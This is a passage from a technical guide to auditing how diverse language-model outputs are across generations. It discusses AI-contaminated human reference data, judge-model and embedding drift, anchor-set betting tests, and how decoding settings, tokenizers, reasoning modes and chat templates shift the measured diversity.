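AI text in the reference also makes rare human answers easier to miss. If 30% of a 60-answer sample is AI text, only 42 answers come from people, and the chance of missing an answer that 1% of people would give rises from 55% to 66%. The models' rare answers, in turn, are counted as human.

### Keeping a usable reference

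The simplest way to keep AI writing out of human reference text is to use archives from before 2022. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) used three sets of survey answers collected before 2020 to ensure that every original answer was human. However, archives cover only the questions asked at the time, and they keep ageing. Models may also have trained on them.

Supervised collection can provide current answers with much less AI text. Participants can answer with a researcher present, or at home in a locked-down browser like those universities use for exams. Supervision costs more and tends to produce small, local samples.

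Milder measures have had mixed results. When Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, they flagged none for AI use, but the drop from 8% could be due to chance. On Mechanical Turk, they blocked copying and pasting but still suspected at least 27.5% of participants of using AI, and 29% gave poor answers, such as "yes" to an open question or something unrelated. For an audit of rare outputs, unrelated answers may be as harmful as AI text, because they look like rare human responses.

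Records of how each answer was entered, such as keystrokes and paste events, help identify copied text. But people can retype an answer from another screen, and AI agents can fill in surveys on their own. In Xu and Malkin's tests in February 2026, Perplexity's agent triggered paste events, while Claude's agent triggered neither paste events nor normal keyboard events. Missing keyboard events are a clue that an agent filled in the survey, but only until agents start to imitate typing.

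Researchers also have to decide which suspicious answers to discard. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed AI answers. Their most common clues were an AI-like style and unusually fast completion, although the participants Xu and Malkin flagged took, if anything, longer than the others. About a third of the 44 treated high similarity between workers' answers as a clue. This is a bad criterion for a diversity reference because removing everyone who wrote that time is a river, for example, would make people look more varied than they are and exaggerate how much the models have narrowed.

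Automatic detectors do worst on the short answers that many probes produce. In Dolezal's tests, the Binoculars detector caught 62% of AI texts of one to ten words and wrongly flagged 35% of human ones. If AI wrote 8% of a set of such answers and the auditor removed everything Binoculars flagged, 87% of the discarded answers would be human. AI would still have written about 5% of the remaining answers.

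Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, score a whole corpus instead of single texts. Their tool measures the variety of the vocabulary, how sharply rare phrases thin out, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable each text is. It then calculates how far these three values, f, lie from their average μ in text from before generative AI:

s = √[(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)]

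Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the three values in the older text, so the score accounts for their usual variation and the correlations between them. A threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms produced between 4.4% and 6.7% in six kinds of human-style text. A simpler threshold had produced up to 21%.

The evidence is still limited. Templates generated most of the "human" test documents, and in the main ranking test, Myakala and colleagues wrote the repetitive contaminating text by hand. Vocabulary variety alone tracked the amount of contamination slightly better than the combined score did (rank correlations of 0.97 and 0.93). The researchers have not yet compared the tool with detectors that judge single documents.

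SynthSentry also has two drawbacks specific to this use. It needs an older, clean reference, so real changes in language can raise the score. It also looks for low variety and a thin tail, so removing the highest-scoring parts of a corpus could make the rest more diverse whether or not AI wrote the parts removed. It is safer to use SynthSentry as a warning that a new corpus needs checking than as a filter.

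Neither the old nor the new human reference is sound on its own, so an audit can report results against both. Suppose the top answer makes up 69% of the model's answers, 36% of those in the old reference and 46% of those in the new one. The model's share is then probably 23 to 33 points higher than it would be among people writing today without AI, provided that contamination has raised the new figure and people's answers have not become more varied since the old reference was collected.

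A small supervised sample can help explain the difference between the two references. About 190 answers to one prompt are enough to distinguish a share of 36% from one of 46% with 80% power. A supervised share close to 36% would mean that most of the difference is contamination, while one close to 46% would mean that people themselves have changed, possibly because they have begun to imitate AI.

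## When the measuring tools change between audits

Two audits that use the same probes and human reference can still produce different results because the scoring software changed between them. The instrument is everything that turns outputs into a score. It may be a few text-cleaning rules for one-word answers, but for paragraphs it can include a claim extractor, an embedding model and a judge model, which is a language model that rates or compares texts.

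| Part of the instrument | Example of a change | Effect on the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding model | The new model gives all texts higher similarities | False narrowing |
| Judge model | The new model recognises more paraphrases | False narrowing |
| Classifier | The new version assigns fewer texts to a rare class | False tail loss |
| Claim extractor | The new version splits sentences into smaller claims | More distinct claims, which can hide narrowing |
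| Normalisation rules | A new rule merges spelling variants | False narrowing |
| Comparison field (the other models in a relative score) | The other models become more alike | Unusual answers score higher, which can hide narrowing |

Switching to a more accurate measuring tool can produce a false trend. Suppose a model gives ten answers equally often, in many different wordings, and an auditor collects 1,000 of them. The judge model fails to match 5% of the answers to their class, and each of those 50 becomes a class of its own. The effective number, exp(H), is then 13.2 instead of 10. For the next audit, the auditor switches to a judge that misses only 1%, and the effective number falls by 20%, to 10.6, although the model hasn't changed.

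Simple text rules can have similar effects. Parikh's census reduces each reply to its last word, so "A common color is blue" counts as "blue". If a new release preferred "Blue is a common color", it would count as "color". Only 0.3% of the census's answers came from replies of more than one word. Merging variants such as "t-rex" and "tyrannosaurus" with a new table also left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.999. But a ranking can stay the same even if every score changes, so this check doesn't show that old and new scores are interchangeable.

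It is easy to overlook how an audit handles unreadable replies. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had pairs of judge models debate which of two answers was better. Their software recorded an unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A and kept no log of how often this happened, so they could not tell how much of the measured effect came from the debate. In a diversity audit, a rule that treats unreadable verdicts as "different" would raise the score whenever a new judge formatted its replies in a way the software could not read.

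### Changing the embedding model

Different embedding models put diversity on different scales, but they often agree about which of two sets is more diverse. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) compared two embedding models on seven datasets. It treats the raw values as not comparable, but the two rankings of experimental settings had an average correlation of 0.91. When Wu and Farnia switched to another embedding model, the effective numbers changed substantially, but the training data still scored higher than the models' output. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated their test of alternative metaphor prompts with a second embedding model, and the prompts ranked in the same order.

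Agreement is weaker for some measures and some kinds of diversity. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, built sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences at five levels of diversity. In separate series, they changed only the number of topics, only how evenly the sentences were spread over the topics, or only how unrelated the topics were. They checked whether 21 measures put the sets in the right order.

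Mean cosine distance, the most widely used of these measures, gave different results with each embedding model. With MiniLM, it was weak at ordering the sets by number of topics and by evenness. With Qwen3 it was reasonable at both, and with E5 it was strong on evenness but weak on number of topics. If an auditor switched from E5 to Qwen3 while a lineage was steadily losing topics, the loss could seem to begin at the switch, because the E5 scores would have barely reflected the earlier losses.

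An auditor can store an embedding model with downloadable weights and rerun it on old texts. If the model is only available as a hosted service, the auditor can embed a few stored texts again at each audit and compare the results with the earlier embeddings. Any difference larger than rounding error means the model has changed.

### The Perspective toxicity service

Perspective, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit, has scored text for toxicity since 2017. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that use or study it. Jigsaw retrained the underlying model without version numbers or a public list of changes. It announced updates only in an online group, and said it could not announce all of them there.

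RealToxicityPrompts is a collection of about 100,000 sentences. Its creators used an early version of Perspective to select equal numbers from four toxicity bands. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) rescored the same sentences in February 2023 and found a large change in the scores.

| Toxicity score | Sentences at release | Sentences in February 2023 |
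|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 25,000 | 48,600 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 25,000 | 25,796 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 25,000 | 19,719 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 25,000 | 5,228 |

The text was identical, but the effective number of bands fell from 4.0 to 3.2, and the most toxic band lost 79% of its sentences. If these had been outputs from two model generations, an auditor would have reported severe tail loss.

The same problem affected HELM, a public benchmark that adds new models over time and kept the old toxicity scores next to the new ones. HELM was only about six months old when Pozzobon's team rescored the stored outputs of all 37 models, but the measured share of toxic output changed for 13 of them, causing 24 changes in rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd place. The researchers recommend keeping a control set of texts and rescoring it whenever a model joins the benchmark. If the control scores have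 changed, every earlier model needs rescoring too.

That remedy requires a tool that still works. Perspective's last day is 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and Jigsaw offers no direct support for migration. Hartmann and colleagues have therefore released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can run a successor on the same texts and see where its scores differ from Perspective's, but they can't use the archive to score a new model's output.

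### What happens when a new judge replaces an old one

Judge models change often because developers keep releasing better ones. Yang and colleagues compared eight judges along two upgrade paths: four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 series. In three of their four datasets, the judge picks the better of two answers. On those three, they ran 18 tests between neighbouring versions. After they corrected for multiple tests, only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters improved accuracy significantly, and only on two datasets. No MiniMax release changed accuracy by more than 2.2 percentage points.

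However, similar accuracy doesn't make two judges interchangeable. If each is right 85% of the time on such choices, they can disagree on 0% to 30% of the items, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. Asking one judge repeatedly doesn't help much either, because it tends to repeat its errors. Using five votes instead of one only raised the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy on a set of difficult comparisons from 46.3% to 48.2%.

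Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had the old and new versions of three open-weight judges rate the same machine-learning research proposals to see how scores for individual items change. The results below come from 220 proposals for Qwen and Gemma and 300 for Mistral, and the average shift is given in standard deviations (SD) of the scores.

| Judge upgrade | Average shift | Change in the top 30% of proposals | Tied pairs |
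|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 SD more lenient | 37% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 SD stricter (could be chance) | 39% | 26% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 SD more lenient | 59% | 86% |

Part of the change in the top 30% is noise, since a judge may score the same text differently each time. The upgrade itself added 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral, so rerunning the same version would account for most of Mistral's 59%. The new Mistral version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, which is better evidence of a fault. It still wrote a specific rationale for each proposal, and rewording the prompt restored part of the spread in its scores.

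How to respond depends on what changed. If all scores moved by a similar amount, a formula can convert old scores to new ones. If items changed rank, no formula based on the old scores can reproduce the new order, because two items with the same old score may now have different ones. Gemma had a change of this kind, although its average shift was small. The new version was 0.80 SD stricter on the weakest third of the proposals and 0.43 SD more lenient on the strongest third. If the judge no longer distinguishes between items, its new scores contain no differences to convert.

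Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 judge calls before any switch. The auditor rejects the new judge if more than half of its scores are identical or if it barely separates sound items from flawed ones. If the old and new judges' rankings of the items differ more than either judge's rankings do between reruns, the auditor rescores the old items or keeps the old judge. Adjusting the scale is enough only if neither problem appears. By this criterion, the rankings changed in all three upgrades, including Qwen's, which Zhang and Yang class mainly as a uniform shift. Rescoring the old items is therefore a safer default than adjusting the scale.

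If the judge in a diversity audit no longer distinguishes between answers, it might put almost all of them in one class. The modal share would then approach 100%, as if the audited model gave only one answer.

### Anchor sets and the betting test

An auditor can detect a changed judge by having it rescore items whose human labels never change. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, developed this method for companies that monitor an AI product continuously with a judge model. When the average score drops, either the product has become worse or the judge has changed. The method has five steps:

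1. People label a set of items, and the auditor freezes the items and the labels. This is the anchor set. In Li's main tests it had 200 items.
2. The judge scores every anchor before monitoring starts. The average gap between its scores and the human labels is the baseline.
3. During monitoring, the judge rescores one randomly chosen anchor for every five product outputs. The product has no influence on the anchors, so only a change in the judge can move the average gap.
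4. A betting test accumulates evidence that the gap has moved.
5. A rule compares the time of any anchor alarm with the time of a separate alarm on the product's scores, and names the judge or the product as the cause.

For the betting test, Li rescales each gap to lie between 0 and 1:

g = (judge's score − human label + 1) / 2

The test starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets that the judge has become harsher, which would push g below its baseline q. Each new anchor multiplies the wealth by

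e = 1 + λ(q − g)

Here λ is the size of the bet. It may depend only on earlier results, and a cap on it keeps the wealth from going negative. If the judge hasn't changed, g averages q and e averages 1, so no betting strategy increases the wealth on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is then at most α, however often anyone checks. Statisticians call a wealth process with this guarantee an e-process and call the test anytime-valid.

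A parallel test bets that the judge has become more lenient. A dataset with five scoring criteria therefore needs ten tests, so Li set the threshold at 10/0.1 = 100 to limit the overall risk of a false alarm to 10%. Suppose q is 0.5 and a stricter prompt lowers the judge's scores by 0.15, which lowers g by 0.075. With λ = 2, the largest bet allowed, the wealth would grow by 15% per anchor without noise and pass 100 after 33 anchors, or 165 product outputs. Real scores are noisy, so alarms take longer.

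After every new anchor, the usual alternative compares a moving window of recent gaps with the baseline and raises an alarm if the difference is significant at the 5% level. Every check adds a chance of a false alarm. In one of Li's datasets, this test raised an alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed, which is about the chance of getting at least one false alarm from 27 independent tests at the 5% level.

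The rule for naming the cause has to allow for a changed judge setting off the product alarm as well. If only one alarm occurs, the rule names the corresponding cause. If both occur, it names the judge, unless the product alarm came first by more than a set number of outputs, called the guard window. Li tested the method on ratings of chatbot answers (HelpSteer2) and of summaries (TL;DR), with these results for a guard window of 300:

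| Test | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Newer judge version detected | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Harsher prompt attributed to the judge | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| False alarms without any change, betting test | 3% | 3% |
| False alarms without any change, moving window | 75% | 67% |

The detection rate depends heavily on the number of anchors. With 50 anchors and one rescoring for every 20 outputs, the method detected the newer version in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. The newer version also gave mostly higher scores, and the product alarm responds only to falling scores, so attribution was easier than it looks. The harsher prompt is a fairer test, but in half of its 120 runs the product had become worse too, and Li counted "judge" as the correct verdict. An alarm attributed to the judge therefore doesn't show that the product is unchanged.

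An auditor who stores the outputs of every model generation can rescore the old ones with the current judge. This shows directly how much the judge's scoring has changed, so the auditor doesn't need a guard window. The betting test is still useful because repeated audits make a false alarm more likely. Ten separate checks of the judge at the 5% level have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

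### Anchors for diversity

Li's anchors are single items with their own scores, but diversity describes a set of outputs, so one metaphor about time can't have a diversity score. For anchors, the auditor can instead use pairs of outputs that people have labelled as the same idea or different ideas, and whole sets that people have sorted by idea.

The pairs show whether the judge's error rate has changed, and the sets show how much this affects the score. The effective number 1/Σpᵢ² is 1 divided by the chance that two random outputs belong to the same class. Suppose the judge always recognises two versions of the same idea but wrongly merges some pairs of different ideas. If the auditor estimates that chance from the judge's verdicts on pairs, the results are:

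| Equally common ideas in the set | Effective number if the judge merges 1% of different pairs | Effective number if it merges 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 7.9 |
| 100 | 50 | 25 |

The same change in the judge lowers the score by 14% for one set and by half for the other. A single correction factor therefore can't work for every generation, and the anchor sets need to range from uniform to highly varied.

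Pairs chosen at random would also be poor at detecting this change. Among 200 pairs of different ideas, the expected number of errors rises only from 2 to 6. The auditor should include many pairs that are hard to tell apart, because judges can be consistent and still miss important differences. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on whether scientific claims go beyond their evidence. At a comparable level of consistency, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of edits that should not have affected it, but changed it after only 31.9% of edits that should have. A judge could therefore keep all its verdicts on an anchor set of easy pairs while getting worse at subtle distinctions.

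Sorting large sets by hand takes a lot of work. Mixing texts from known topics in known proportions, as Su and colleagues did, takes less work and can supplement hand sorting, although about 18% of their sentences were not about their assigned topic.

The betting test can use whole sets if each draw is one randomly chosen anchor set and g is the rescaled gap between the judge's diversity score and the human score. The test's guarantee would no longer hold if all 1,225 pairs from a set of 50 outputs were fed in one after another. If the judge misreads one output, it may get up to 49 of those pairs wrong, so earlier errors would predict later ones.

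### When the comparison field moves

Because surprisal also depends on the other models' answers, a change in the field can hide narrowing. Suppose a generation of a model answers oak 70% of the time and maple 30%, and its successor narrows to 80% and 20%. Over the same period, the other models go from 80% oak and 20% maple to 95% and 5%. The average surprisal, without smoothing, is then:

| | Earlier field | Later field |
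|---|---|---|
| Earlier generation | 0.92 bits | 1.35 bits |
| Later generation | 0.72 bits | 0.92 bits |

An auditor who scores each generation against the field of its own time gets 0.92 bits both times and misses the narrowing. The auditor can detect it by scoring both generations against the same field, and either field works.

The field seems to change slowly when its members stay the same. Parikh's figure for the Jensen–Shannon divergence over three months was 0.031 bits, barely above the noise floor of 0.028. The divergence reaches 1 bit when two distributions have no answer in common. The 0.003-bit excess is about what a two-answer category would produce if its split went from 50–50 to 56–44. The most common answer changed in 2 of the 31 categories, from sapphire to diamond for gemstones and from ant to butterfly for insects. The gemstone change means little, because diamond and sapphire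 are nearly tied in the full panel, at 30% and 27%.

Changing which models are in the field can matter more for an individual model. Excluding each model's relatives left the overall ranking almost unchanged (correlation 0.993), but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gained 0.16 bits and rose from 25th to 17th place. In an audit of one lineage, adding its earlier releases to the field would make later ones look more conventional, so it is better to leave the whole lineage out.

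### Freezing or replacing an instrument

The simplest protection is to freeze the whole instrument, including weights, prompts, code and the rules for handling unreadable replies. Hartmann and colleagues recommend open-weight models with clear version numbers for new projects, since the provider of a closed service can change or withdraw it.

But a frozen instrument can become unsuitable for newer outputs. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers often validate judge models on older systems and then assume that they will work on future ones. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text. If a frozen diversity tool had the same limit and a new generation of the model began every answer with a similar introduction, the tool would report a drop in diversity even if the rest of each answer had become more varied.

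To detect this, people can label some outputs from each new generation. If the instrument still agrees with people on the old anchors but agrees less on the new outputs, it is probably no longer suitable. The auditor should then replace it after a period in which the old and new instruments both score the same outputs from several generations. If the auditor has kept all the outputs, the new instrument can rescore every generation, and no conversion is necessary. A decline that both instruments show is more convincing than one that only the new instrument shows.

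If some old outputs are missing, the auditor has to convert their old scores to the new scale, which is risky. Zhang and Yang fitted a linear formula on 24 anchors and tested it on other proposals. The formula increased the average gap between old and new scores from 0.175 to 0.201 SD for Qwen and from 0.055 to 0.743 SD for Gemma. The old Gemma judge had scored all the anchors between 6 and 8, so they provided too little information about the rest of the scale. When fitted on 80 randomly chosen proposals instead, the formula removed at least two-thirds of the average gap in 77% of trials for Qwen but only 23% for Gemma.

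### How linking errors accumulate

Each conversion from an old instrument to a new one adds an error to every later comparison with the baseline. Suppose the ratio between the two instruments' scores varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 10%. If the auditor averages the ratio over 25 prompts, its standard error is 10%/√25, or 2%. Independent errors partly cancel, so their combined size grows with the square root of the number of conversions. Errors in the same direction compound, so if every conversion makes scores 2% too low, the score after nine conversions is 0.98⁹, or 83%, of its true value.

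| Replacements | Typical error if errors are independent | Error if each conversion is 2% too low |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 4 | 4% | 8% |
| 9 | 6% | 17% |

A systematic error of this kind would look like steady narrowing. Drawing more samples from the audited model would not reduce it, because the error comes from the conversion. Using more prompts for the double scoring reduces only the random part of the error.

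An auditor can avoid a chain of conversions by using each new instrument to score the stored outputs of the first generation. The comparison with the baseline then needs no conversion, however many instruments came in between. This works only if the auditor has kept the original outputs as well as their scores.

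## Decoding settings, chat templates and tokenizers

Measured diversity can change even when the probes, reference, instrument and model weights stay the same. The weights determine how likely each next token is, but the provider's software controls how tokens are drawn from those probabilities, what text surrounds the user's question and how much the model reasons before it answers. In Parikh's census, the open-weight model Nemotron 3.5 Lightning had an average surprisal of 1.90 bits through a public service and 3.57 bits on a local computer. Apart from one outlier, the 105 models in the panel ranged only from 1.00 to 3.68 bits.

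### Temperature and truncation

At each step, the software has a probability p for every token in the vocabulary. The temperature T reshapes these probabilities:

qᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T)

At temperature T = 1, the model's token probabilities stay as they are. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the most likely tokens, and at T = 0 the software always picks the most likely one (greedy decoding). Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens.

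These settings affect the tail most. In the earlier instrument example, people gave nine common answers 10% of the time each and ten rare answers 1% of the time each. A model with exactly these probabilities, and one token per answer, would produce the following:

| Setting | Share of rare answers | Effective number, exp(H) |
|---|---|---|
| T = 1, no truncation | 10% | 12.6 |
| T = 0.5, no truncation | 1.1% | 9.6 |
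| T = 1, top-p = 0.9 | 0% | 9.0 |

Sampling with top-p at 0.9 cuts off the entire tail of a model's distribution, even if the model matches people perfectly. Schaeffer and colleagues used this value for their metaphors to match the original Hivemind study, so their samples omit up to a tenth of the probability at every token.

Raising the temperature spreads out the answers but never changes which token is most likely. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, asked models for a random digit from 0 to 9. With reasoning off, OLMo-3-7B-Think gave the digit 3 a probability of 69%. By the formula above, that probability would still be 40% at a temperature of 2. The researchers tried temperatures up to 10 on other models, but the samples never passed a test of whether they followed the requested distribution. At the highest temperatures, many replies became unreadable.

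An auditor who leaves the settings alone relies on defaults that differ between models and, as *LLM Code Smells* (2026) warns, may change over time. Recommended values can differ even between closely related models. *AIDABench* (2026) lists a temperature of 1.0 for the reasoning version of Moonshot's Kimi K2 and 0.6 for the turbo version. Setting temperature and top-p explicitly may still leave other defaults in place, as in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026), where a Gemini Flash-Lite model kept its default top-k limit.

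### Which services apply a temperature request

Parikh reran the census requesting a temperature of 0, which took effect on 58 of 105 routes. (A route is a model as reached through OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards requests to hosting companies.) It did not take effect on the other 47, which included every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on. In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) found no temperature control in 33 of 205 models, a lower proportion than in Parikh's census. These were 27 OpenAI reasoning models, five Anthropic models from Claude Opus 4.7 onward, and one Google model.

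The studies used different panels and criteria. Dai and Fan counted models that reject the setting or are known to ignore it. Parikh counted a request as effective if self-distinctness over four runs fell by at least 0.05, a drop that is hardly possible for very repetitive models. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged about 1.2 different answers in eight runs, so its self-distinctness over four runs can be at most about 0.30. The minimum is 0.25, so even full compliance would barely meet the threshold. The 58 is therefore probably an undercount. The threshold may also explain why Claude Sonnet 4.6 counts as compliant in Dai and Fan's study but not in Parikh's, although the gateway could also be responsible.

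Some services openly reject changes to sampling settings. *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra accepts only the default temperature of 1. Other services silently ignore the changes, which is worse for an audit because the log will show a setting that was never applied. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) describes a gateway that accepted temperature requests for OpenAI's reasoning models and dropped them without notice. The same model can also behave differently depending on how the auditor reaches it. A developer's forum post, *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, reports that Opus 4.7 returns an error for non-default sampling settings, while OpenRouter states that they "will be ignored". Schmalbach reports that Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash also ignores non-default settings, and that later generations will return an error.

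A temperature of 0 doesn't guarantee identical replies, even where it applies. Dai and Fan tested ten models five times each to measure how long a list of identical items each could count reliably. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the only one fixed at temperature 0, had the most variable results, from 370 to 424 items. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) compared default settings with temperature 0 in 2,880 generations on four services. For one model, GLM-4.7, the difference between the two settings was too small to distinguish from chance. Across all four, the answer category at temperature 0 matched the most common default category only 89.6% of the time, so greedy decoding doesn't reliably give the modal answer.

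Where the temperature setting works, lowering it can remove most of a model's apparent originality. At temperature 0, the surprisal of WizardLM-2, an older open-weight model, fell from 3.04 to 0.94 bits. Microsoft's Phi-4 fell from 5.30 to 3.32 bits but remained the most unusual model in the panel. If an auditor had sampled one generation at temperature 1 and the next at 0, a drop of this size would look like severe narrowing. At each audit, the auditor can check whether the setting works by sending some prompts with widely varying answers at both temperatures.

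### How the tokenizer changes the answers

Temperature acts on tokens rather than whole answers, so its effect depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose a model asked to name a fruit answers apple with probability 0.6, and mango and mandarin with probability 0.2 each. If every word is one token, a temperature of 0.5 squares these probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, so the probability of apple rises to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04), or about 0.82.

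Now suppose that mango and mandarin both begin with the token "man". The first choice is between apple at 0.6 and "man" at 0.4, so apple rises only to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 69%. The second choice, between the two endings, stays even.

| | T = 1, either tokenizer | T = 0.5, one token per word | T = 0.5, shared first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 60% | 82% | 69% |
| Mango | 20% | 9% | 15% |
| Mandarin | 20% | 9% | 15% |
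| Effective number | 2.59 | 1.82 | 2.29 |

If a new generation gave each word its own token, an audit at temperature 0.5 would report a 21% fall in the effective number, from 2.29 to 1.82, although the model's answer probabilities hadn't changed. At temperature 1 without truncation, the tokenizer makes no difference. Top-p results also depend on the tokenizer. At a top-p of 0.75, mango and mandarin both survive if they share a token, but one of them is lost if each word has its own.

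Overlaps like this occur in practice, as with "move left" and "move right", which Gu and colleagues point out share a first token. A shared first token can also make greedy decoding miss the most likely answer. If apple has a probability of 0.4 and the other two answers have 0.3 each, their shared first token "man" has a probability of 0.6, so the model never outputs apple at temperature 0.

Entropy per token is misleading for a related reason. In the original example, the entropy of the answer is 1.37 bits with either tokenizer. When each word is one token, the entropy per token is also 1.37 bits. With the shared token, apple takes one token and the other words take two, so the average answer is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4 tokens long and the entropy per token is 0.98 bits. This 29% drop is due only to how the tokenizer splits words.

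Entropy per answer and entropy per byte both avoid the problem. (An unaccented English letter takes one byte in standard encoding.) The average answer here has 5.6 bytes, which gives 0.24 bits per byte with either tokenizer. Entropy per answer suits short answers. For fixed human passages, loss per byte is better because every generation has the same denominator. For free text, bits per byte can still change if a generation starts writing longer or more formulaic answers, so the auditor should also report length.

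Tokenizers sometimes change within a lineage. According to the forum post, the Opus 4.7 tokenizer uses up to 1.35 times as many tokens for the same input. An increase of that size would lower the average loss per token on a passage by 26% if the passage's total probability stayed the same. It would also make a fixed limit on output tokens cut answers off sooner.

### Reasoning modes

Many recent models can reason in writing before answering, and some let the user switch this off. Parikh tested 25 models that have this option, both as served and with reasoning off. Average surprisal was 1.54 bits as served and 2.10 bits with reasoning off, and 22 of the 25 models gave more conventional answers as served. The 0.56-bit difference is about as large as the gap between Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (1.76 bits) and Claude Sonnet 5 (1.19 bits).

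Reasoning doesn't always make answers more alike, though. When Gu's team turned reasoning off and asked Qwen3 for a random number from 1 to 100, the model answered 42 every time. The tasks may explain the difference, since reasoning can help a model vary a random pick but may lead it to the most typical example when it has to name a tree. An auditor therefore has to measure the effect of reasoning on the audit's own prompts and can't apply a standard correction.

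Providers change the default amount of reasoning between generations. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.5 Flash* says the default effort fell from high in Gemini 3 Flash Preview to medium in Gemini 3.5 Flash. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, applications that ran without reasoning on Claude Opus 4.8 have to disable it explicitly on Opus 5 to keep the old behavior. Gateways can also change how they handle these settings. OpenRouter ignored its general reasoning-effort setting for Claude 4.6 and newer models until 22 June 2026, when it began passing the setting on. The same request to the same weights could therefore produce different amounts of reasoning before and after that date.

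The lowest reasoning setting may not turn reasoning off. At the "minimal" level, a Gemini Pro model in *Silicon Samples* still used about 260 reasoning tokens per call, while Flash-Lite used none. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service, accepts neither a reasoning setting nor a temperature setting. In the same study, Gemini 3.1 Pro ran out of tokens on 20 of 600 questions. If unusual answers take longer to reach, dropping such replies would make the model's output look less diverse. Auditors should record the number of reasoning tokens for every reply and which replies ran out of tokens.

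### System prompts and rewording

A system prompt is text that the provider or an application developer puts before the conversation, often without showing it to the user. Schaeffer and colleagues' five variants of the metaphor prompt suggest how much such text can affect diversity. Asking for the work of a poet who avoids clichés raised the effective rank of the pooled responses from 43.7 to 120.2, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise by more than chance.

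Two of the variants did reduce the most common idea's share, from 48% to about 35% of the responses that a language model could assign to an idea. Length doesn't explain the gains in the embedding measures, because the variant with the largest gain produced the shortest responses. If a provider put the same instruction in a hidden system prompt, an audit of the service would show an increase in diversity even though the model hadn't been retrained.

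### Chat templates

Developers train chat models on conversations in a fixed format, with special markers around each turn. The chat template puts a user's text into this format and may also add a system prompt. The Qwen2.5 template, for instance, can include a sentence telling the model that it is Qwen and a helpful assistant.

Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, tested five instruction-tuned models of up to 8 billion parameters on nine tasks, with and without the template. For six tasks, they drew ten responses to each of 512 prompts and measured the mean cosine distance between responses to the same prompt. For the other three (news stories, travel destinations and books), they drew 1,024 responses and measured the entropy of the topics or titles. All samples used a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9. Diversity was higher without the template in 41 of the 45 comparisons.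 On one of the story-completion tasks, ROCStory, the mean distances were:

| Model | With template | Without template |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.192 | 0.385 |
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT | 0.392 | 0.555 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.176 | 0.374 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.211 | 0.467 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 0.260 | 0.372 |

The entropy results are harder to interpret, because many of the values are above 1, which the paper's own formula does not allow.

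To find out which part of the template mattered, the researchers also tested meaningless markers and plain labels for the user and the assistant. The bare instruction gave the most diverse output, and even plain labels reduced diversity. Raising the temperature increased diversity less with the template than without it. With the template, asking a small Llama model to be creative raised its ROCStory score only from 0.199 to 0.226, compared with 0.377 for the bare instruction.

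Some of the extra variety may come from using a model in a format it wasn't trained for. Yun's team fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B with the template, then tested it with and without the template. Removing the template reduced its score on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, from 39% to 24%. A second version, fine-tuned on plain instructions, scored 44% on the same test. Its ROCStory diversity was 0.398, much closer to the first version's score with the template (0.365) than without it (0.474). But on two question-answering tasks, the second version was more diverse than the first, with or without the template. The format mismatch therefore explains much of the diversity gain on ROCStory, but not on every task.

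Auditors should use each model generation's own official chat template and store the exact text that reaches the model. Using an old template with a new generation could keep the model from following instructions properly and so make its outputs look more varied.

### The same weights on different hosts

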